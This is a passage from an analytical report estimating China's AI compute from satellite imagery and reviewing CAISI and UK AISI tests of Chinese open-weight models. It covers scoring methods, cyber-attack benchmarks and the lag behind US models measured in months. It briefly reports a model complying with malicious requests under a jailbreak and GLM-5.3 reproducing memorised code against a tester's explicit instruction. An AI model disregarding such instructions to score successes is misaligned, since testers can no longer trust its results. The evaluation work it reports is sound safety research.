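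The dates are also approximate. The timeline has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026, and a building that was running when a satellite passed could have started weeks earlier.

Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They concluded that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Cs would be roughly a ninth of those Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, so the estimate is possible. This is a weak check, because the estimate relies on the same sales figures.

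There is better evidence for the power supply. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared its figure of 286 MW with the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Xataka doesn't say whether those figures are for the servers alone. A substation normally supplies a whole site, and Epoch AI assumes by default that a site needs 1.4 times its IT power for a company like Huawei. On that basis the substation could support about 217 MW of servers, just enough for four buildings at 76% occupancy but too little for four full ones.

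### Comparison with the largest American site

In November 2026 Epoch AI put Horinger's computing power at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 is growing fast, so the percentage depends on the date of its figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, last updated in August, estimates 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power as of June 2026. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are 7.3% of that. Colossus 2 therefore has 13.7 times as much computing power, which fits Cottier and Bye's "about 14 times". The 7% figure almost certainly compares Horinger in August with Colossus 2 in June.

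Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW. By that estimate, Horinger has 5.5% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2. If Horinger's fourth building opens in December as forecast and Colossus 2 has not grown again by then, the share will return to 7%.

The difference between 5.5% and 7% is small compared with the uncertainty about Horinger, whose 90% interval alone runs from 2% to 10% of the newer Colossus 2 figure. The Colossus 2 estimate is more certain because SpaceX's share-listing filing gave the number of processors and their power for several stages of the site.

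Horinger compares better on electricity, with 14% of Colossus 2's IT power. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt because it uses newer Nvidia chips. The next Horinger building will probably widen that gap. It can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that 76% of that capacity will be filled. That would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, about half an H100 per chip. H100-equivalents don't reflect the fast memory of the 950DT, the version Epoch AI expects there.

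### Other Chinese sites

The data-centre operator VNET has a campus at Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, that may be larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW in four buildings, all running since December 2025. The estimate assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs.

The two estimates rest on different assumptions. VNET's figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts for each 910C, including its share of the server and network, while Horinger's imply about 1.6. Applying Horinger's ratio to VNET would reduce the 123,000 to about 106,000. Epoch AI's timeline for VNET also doesn't mention a deduction for empty racks. If the analysts made none, a deduction like Horinger's would lower that to about 81,000, the same as the Horinger estimate. The opening dates are also less certain, since Epoch AI mostly got them by adding three months to the date each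 building looked complete.

Epoch AI expects VNET's campus to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. Reaching that with Huawei's 910C chips alone would take about 510,000 of them, more than half of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. New buildings at the campus are good evidence of available space and power, but weaker evidence that enough chips will arrive to fill them.

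Estimates of the computing capacity of Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, depend heavily on the type of chip assumed. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia H20s. In a table from about June 2026, Epoch AI had put the site at 130,000, roughly what it would have with H100s. Its July page lists no images newer than December 2025, so the fourfold cut apparently came from a change of assumptions.

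One of the December images contained unusually direct evidence that some chillers at Zhangbei were off. Snow had settled in their fan openings, and warm air from a working chiller would have melted it.

DeepSeek's project in Inner Mongolia is so far known mostly from press reports. Bloomberg's sources said in July 2026 that the company planned a 1 GW data centre at Ulanqab, partly operational by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to Oladimeji (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports a plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, ten times the Huawei allocation that Liang reportedly described to investors in July. At the power per chip implied by Epoch AI's Horinger forecast, 160,000 chips would need about 280 MW and provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The two reports are compatible if the 160,000 chips are a first phase.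 Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), so identifying DeepSeek's site in satellite images would probably require a local filing or an address.

### What satellite images miss

Images rarely show who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus but marks both as speculative. The problem is worse abroad. In its June table, Epoch AI estimated that DayOne's Nusajaya data centre in Johor, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as Horinger. It left both owner and user blank. If a Chinese company rents most of those chips, it has more computing there than Epoch AI estimates for VNET's whole campus, but a survey of buildings in China would miss it.

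Training a model and serving users both produce heat, so outsiders can't use a data centre's cooling equipment to tell how much of each it does. Cottier and Bye rely on Huawei documents for evidence of Horinger's purpose. These describe servers designed mainly to train and run large models, so the split between the two is unknown.

A site's total is also a poor guide to the largest training run it could support. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents may therefore never work together on a single task. A developer could also spread a training run over several sites, which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, expect companies to do more often as electricity at any one site runs short.

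Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. Horinger was below that size until the summer of 2026. Some buildings also have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips without fans visible from above, though this gets harder as chips use more power. Owners could also hide equipment deliberately.

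Poor free maps make data centres in China harder to find. Architecture of Territory, a group at ETH Zurich, mapped the data centres around Zhangjiakou, the area that includes Zhangbei. The group's 2026 publication, *The Production of Cloud*, documents blurred satellite images, roads on Google Maps that run through the buildings, and little information on Baidu Maps. Commercial satellite images solve the blurring, but only for an analyst who already knows where to look. In the United States, building and air-quality permits often give the address, the number of buildings planned and the size of the generators. In China, the September filing at Horinger gave Epoch AI only an approximate completion date for one building.

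### How much public datasets cover

Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. They estimate that these systems hold 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. China has 15% of the computing capacity they found, and the United States about 75%. China's share here is higher than any of the chip-count shares above, even the one that includes rented chips. Either the dataset covers a larger part of China's capacity than of America's, or China's share has fallen since.

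The public dataset is also less precise about China. It rounds figures for Chinese systems to one significant figure, according to the website *US vs China*. A cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000 and one of 15,000 as 20,000. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers*, which now hosts the dataset, also rates how likely each cluster is to exist in roughly the form described.

Epoch AI's directory of data centres covers more computing with fewer entries. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing (90% interval 30–79%). Most of its sites are American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites from other countries to balance the list.

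Coverage of China is probably much lower than 46%. Horinger, VNET's campus and Zhangbei add up to 236,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye say Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, is probably at least as large as Horinger, and adding 81,000 for it brings the total to about 317,000. That is about 12% of the 2.6 million H100-equivalents in the Chinese government's total for September 2026, or 17% of ChinaTalk's April count of chips inside China. The rest could be in smaller data centres or in large ones that nobody has identified, and some of it may not exist if the national totals are too high.

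## Testing released models

Testers have to run a model to find out how good it is, because chip counts and satellite images can't show this. An open-weight release lets them run it without the developer's help. Testers who use the developer's online service have to send it every question, and the developer could keep the questions and train its next model on them. The developer can also change the model at any time. With downloaded weights, the questions stay on the tester's servers, and anyone can run the same model again a year later.

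CAISI, the main government tester of Chinese models, belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It published its first five evaluations of Chinese models under the old name.

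### How CAISI runs a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest description of the procedure. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. They stored the weights as 8-bit numbers instead of the original 16-bit ones because Z.ai appears to do this for its customers. Shorter numbers save memory but can make a model slightly less accurate.

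To check their set-up, the staff then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and one on a mathematics competition. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, they reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score. A match rules out gross errors such as damaged weights. It is a weaker check on long tasks in which the model uses tools, because each GPQA question needs only a single answer, so a fault in the software that connects the model to its tools would not affect the score.

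The largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A government can rent that many chips, but few universities can, so fewer outsiders are likely to repeat a test on a model this size.

In many of CAISI's tests, the model works on a task over many steps, writing files, running commands and reading the results. A model allowed to work longer usually solves more tasks, so CAISI gives every model the same budget of "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts in full, and each new token it reads counts as 23% of a token. The model also rereads its whole record at every step, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 2% of a token. For example, a model that writes 200,000 tokens and reads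 300,000 new ones over 100 steps might process 25 million input tokens in total, for a weighted count of 200,000 + 69,000 + 500,000 = 769,000. That fits the budget of 1 million for CAISI's harder programming and hacking tasks but exceeds the 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of fixing real software faults.

CAISI also connects every model to its tools with the same software, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a developer may have trained its model to work with different software. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and CAISI names the software and the token budget among the likely reasons. Its scores are therefore best for comparing models within one evaluation. A token budget also does not account for price, so a cheap model gets no credit for the extra attempts a user could afford.

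### One scale for many benchmarks

CAISI combines the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, p is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the observed successes and failures, so the method can compare models given different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

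CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds. The general formula is:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

In its evaluation of V4-Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. If V4-Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time. Each score has a 95% interval of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 11 to 18.

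The percentages for whole benchmarks look much closer than a ratio of 14 suggests:

| Benchmark | Subject | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
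| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

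GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the hacking puzzles and V4-Pro scored 32%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were only about five times V4-Pro's. That is compatible with 14 times the odds on each task, because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose V4-Pro solves a third of a benchmark's tasks 95% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 1% of the time, for an average of 49%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 68%, because it has little room to improve on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones. The average scores therefore understate the gap on tasks of medium difficulty.

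The V4-Pro figure for the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on a sample of them and used the fitted formula to predict its results on the rest.

### Where V4-Pro fell behind

The mathematics contests contribute almost nothing to the 460-point difference. Together they contain 143 problems, and V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by fewer than three. In item response theory, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time. An easy contest problem therefore gives about a ninth as much information as a well-matched task, and a much stronger model could hardly score higher on these contests.

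V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and by at most 7 points on everything else. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test in the table, so that one test appears to count for as much as the three mathematics contests combined. Weighting every task equally, or leaving out abstract reasoning, would change the overall score.

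DeepSeek's technical report had made V4-Pro look better, with benchmark scores about level with those of GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both about two months old at the time. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This is one of several estimates of China's lag. Most of the disagreement is visible in CAISI's own table. V4-Pro beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests and nearly ties it on GPQA-Diamond, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the three benchmarks where V4-Pro is furthest behind GPT-5.5. A developer can see its scores before choosing which to publish, whereas CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

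V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, and by 34 on PortBench, whose tasks are not. The difference could mean that DeepSeek trained on the public tasks, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has almost the same profile, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Smaller or cheaper models may do worse on PortBench because it is harder, whoever made them. V4-Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, even though they are public. Distillation could also explain uneven scores.

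In December 2025, CAISI had already reported uneven scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93% to 92%, but scored 40% against GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

### GLM-5.2 and a change of tests

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. It judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, each with a standard error of about four points. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%.

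GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that both took. The exception was the hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 led 39% to 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4-Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with a model released four months later. Part of that apparent progress probably comes from a change in the tests. Between May and July, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4-Pro's weakest benchmarks, and added ExploitBench, on which V4-Pro had no score. CAISI also refits the scale for each evaluation, so scores from different evaluations aren't directly comparable.

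ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for how far they get towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. A week after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a few tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They had apparently tested a copy hosted by someone else. UK AISI, which had tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro itself, said it would run the same tests on K3 once the weights were out.

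K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models managed it on about 20.

The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test is evidence about small, poorly protected networks. K3 might do far worse against a company that monitors its network.

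K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider interval for that reason, but the interval accounts only for the small number of tasks, not for the possibility that ExploitBench is a poor guide to general hacking ability. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 figures, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 won by 71% to 66% on the hacking puzzles, so an overall score from either benchmark alone would misjudge one of the two models.

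GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also rose, from 21% in the first report to 24% in the joint one. The joint report does not explain the change. The standard error in the first report was 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely cause, and the testers probably changed something in the set-up. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, and capped each attempt at 300 messages. The shift is smaller than K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint test, so the ranking of the two models is probably correct. But a three-point difference between scores from two separate reports means very little.

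Other testers' results for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, differ even more. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate, not identical test by Irregular. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reported both companies' findings on GLM-5.3. It also reported that the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, which a count of successes alone would not show.

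### Disputes over CAISI's results

Nobody outside CAISI can check its PortBench scores, because the tasks are secret. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of the benchmark, but its July assessment described it in only one paragraph. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which is the argument for secrecy.

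CAISI's main finding also holds without PortBench. V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by similar margins on ARC-AGI-2, which the independent ARC Prize Foundation maintains, and on the hacking puzzles, which outsiders can run. GLM-5.2 trailed on ExploitBench, which is also public.

Keeping PortBench's tasks secret may protect the test less well from American developers than from Chinese ones. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services, so it has to send the tasks to outside servers to test the American models. If the American developers kept the tasks and trained on them, their later models' scores would be inflated, but there is no evidence that they have done this.

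The second dispute is about CAISI's impartiality. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed to a private index that showed China's lag holding steady, while CAISI's chart showed it widening. The suspicion has some basis. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". NIST's official announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, includes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

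The results themselves look less partisan. CAISI published near-ties in mathematics and found in May that V4-Pro cost less than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. In September 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Ten months later it found that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack that tries to hijack a model with planted instructions. Reuters reported that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models in cyber ability. That is a smaller gap than Barry estimated for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

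CAISI's choice to test American models with their outer safeguards disabled does favour those models. The safeguards would block many hacking tasks, so disabling them is the right way to measure the most a model can do. But ordinary customers get the American models with safeguards on, while anyone can run the Chinese ones without any, so the gap may be smaller in practice for somebody choosing a tool for security work.

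CAISI compared V4-Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The comparison covered seven benchmarks and counted only tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of the benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI had found one American model 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best.

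Much depends on the kind of work, as DeepSeek and OpenAI price tokens differently:

| Price per million tokens | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

The 100-step task in the earlier example would cost about $1.58 with V4-Pro and $2.98 with GPT-5.4 mini, assuming both used the same number of tokens. Summarising a new 100,000-token document in 1,000 tokens would cost about 18 cents with V4-Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI had a reasonable rule for choosing the American model: it compared models of similar ability and picked the toughest competitor on price. But its result doesn't show whether Chinese models are generally cheaper or more expensive, and it leaves out users who run the open weights on their own chips.

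### Late and missing results

A government can also distort the picture by choosing what to publish and when. CAISI's first five publications on Chinese models differ a good deal in speed and coverage:

| Model | Released | Results published | Delay | Censorship results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (with two later models) | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About eight months | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Yes |
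| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 days | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | No |

Testing took only a small part of the longest delay. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months while its leaders hesitated. The official also called CAISI underfunded and estimated that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. For GLM-5.2, nine of the 31 days came after CAISI (2026) had finished the work.

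On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to complain about CAISI (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His complaint concerned propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, not whether CAISI was still publishing results at all. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study these and publish the results "as appropriate". The table supports his complaint. The letter also asked about press reports that CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports", and about its leadership. One director had lasted four days in April and the next had resigned in July after three months.

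The missing results matter because the earlier ones were mixed. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English. That is hard to reconcile with the former official's claim that CAISI had found such alignment increasing with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. Private testers have since studied this too. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages for the testing company Vals AI. Some Chinese models freely criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

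CAISI has published little about Chinese models since the letter. On 24 November 2026, NIST listed one further evaluation of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and a guidance document on handling incidents. It listed nothing on V4.1-Flash, Qwen4-Max or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model on a widely used private index in November.

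Developers can also delay testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. During that time, nobody else could run the model on their own servers. To test Qwen4-Max or GLM-5.4 without the weights, CAISI would have to send its held-out questions to a Chinese company's servers or leave those questions out of the test.

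## Expressing the gap in months or per cent

A 460-point lead means little to people who don't work with test scores, so testers usually restate it as time by asking how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. The length of that lead matters in Washington. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China.

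### Converting a score into months

The simplest method is to find the first American model that scored as high as the Chinese model and count the months between their release dates. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about level with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, about eight and a half months later. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's best models, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and found the lines roughly eight months apart.

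Epoch AI bases its conversions on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. CAISI estimates the difficulty of every task, whereas the ECI has two numbers for each benchmark: the ability a model needs to score 50%, and how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI measured the gap between Chinese and American models for every day from 2023 to December 2025. For each day it took the best Chinese score so far, went back to the last day when the leading American model was no better, and counted the time between the two days. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly,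 so the average is more informative than the figure for any one day.

Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the gap in months depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 above GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 5.3 months after the first and 4.4 months after the second. Trend lines gave a gap of 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they favour neither country, but admits that they can hide a sudden jump, which could be unfair to K3.

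The choice of start date matters more when American releases are further apart. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data from May. GPT-5 scored slightly lower, and the first American model to score clearly above K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. K2.6 was therefore 8.4 months behind counting from GPT-5's release and 5.0 months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's. Epoch AI's method uses the later date, while CAISI's comparison of V4-Pro with GPT-5 uses the earlier one. The two organisations probably disagree less than their published figures suggest, since both put a leading Chinese model of April 2026 close to GPT-5.

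### What counts as catching up

Scores also have errors, so the analyst has to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as equal. In its comparison of China with the United States, Epoch AI treated models within one ECI point as equal. By that rule, no Chinese model had caught up with OpenAI's o3 by December 2025, eight months after o3's release. The best Chinese models scored about 145.3 and o3 scored 146.8, so a tolerance of two points would have counted them as equal and shortened the gap.

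In a later study of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI used a statistical method called the bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every model's score each time. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the draws. By this rule, the best open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The average is six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

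The 5% rule makes poorly measured models look closer to the frontier. A model with few benchmark results has a very uncertain score, which will beat a stronger model's score in some of the draws by luck. The four-month figure is therefore best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data, and the six-month figure is closer to a best estimate.

The same study put the average gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Another analysis by Epoch AI found that the top ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, American laboratories need about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same set of scores can therefore give a gap of four, six, seven or eight and a half months without any error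 in arithmetic.

### Public and private benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the rules. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It found that open models were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4–6 months on public ones. The results were almost the same for Chinese open models alone from July 2024 onwards. Before then, the leading open models included Meta's Llama, and the Chinese ones were further behind.

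The study divides each benchmark into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, which gives a gap of 4.3 months. The results are based on about 110 crossings. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the study used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which crossings to trust, and its human authors overruled some of Claude's rejections.

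A strong new model can close several gaps at once, including old ones. If V4-Pro had an official score of about 46% on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, as in CAISI's results, it would match models that American companies released five months earlier. It would also be the first open model to cross lower thresholds that American models had crossed eight or nine months earlier, and the study would count both gaps. Counting both is a fair way to measure how long American leads last, but it exaggerates how far behind the new model is.

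Other biases raise the private figure. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower those models' scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. ARC's testers send their semi-private questions to American developers' own servers. If this access helped the developers, their models crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have.

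The public figure has the opposite problem, because developers can tune a model to a public test. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies routinely buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Tuning would shrink the measured gap only if the makers of open models do it more, or gain more from it. Epoch AI finds this plausible, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Developers also report some of the public scores themselves. In the WeirdML team's data, every first crossing by an open model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rests on a self-reported score.

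Private benchmarks are the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, though their estimate of 8–10 months is probably somewhat too high. For general ability in spring 2026, a lag of about seven or eight months fits the private results, CAISI's test and the conversion from ECI points.

### The published figures side by side

Several recent estimates cover only hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks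 on whole networks, where the gap was about seven months. UK AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios and because a model may fail a long attack through poor planning rather than poor hacking skills.

Epoch AI's newest figure, from November 2026, is also about hacking. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware presented this as a general gap in intelligence and forecast that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. In September, Tom's Hardware had reported an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open models were about four months behind.

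| Estimate | What it compares | Period or date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 or 6, depending on the rule |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier, its own judgement | April 2026 | 3–6 |
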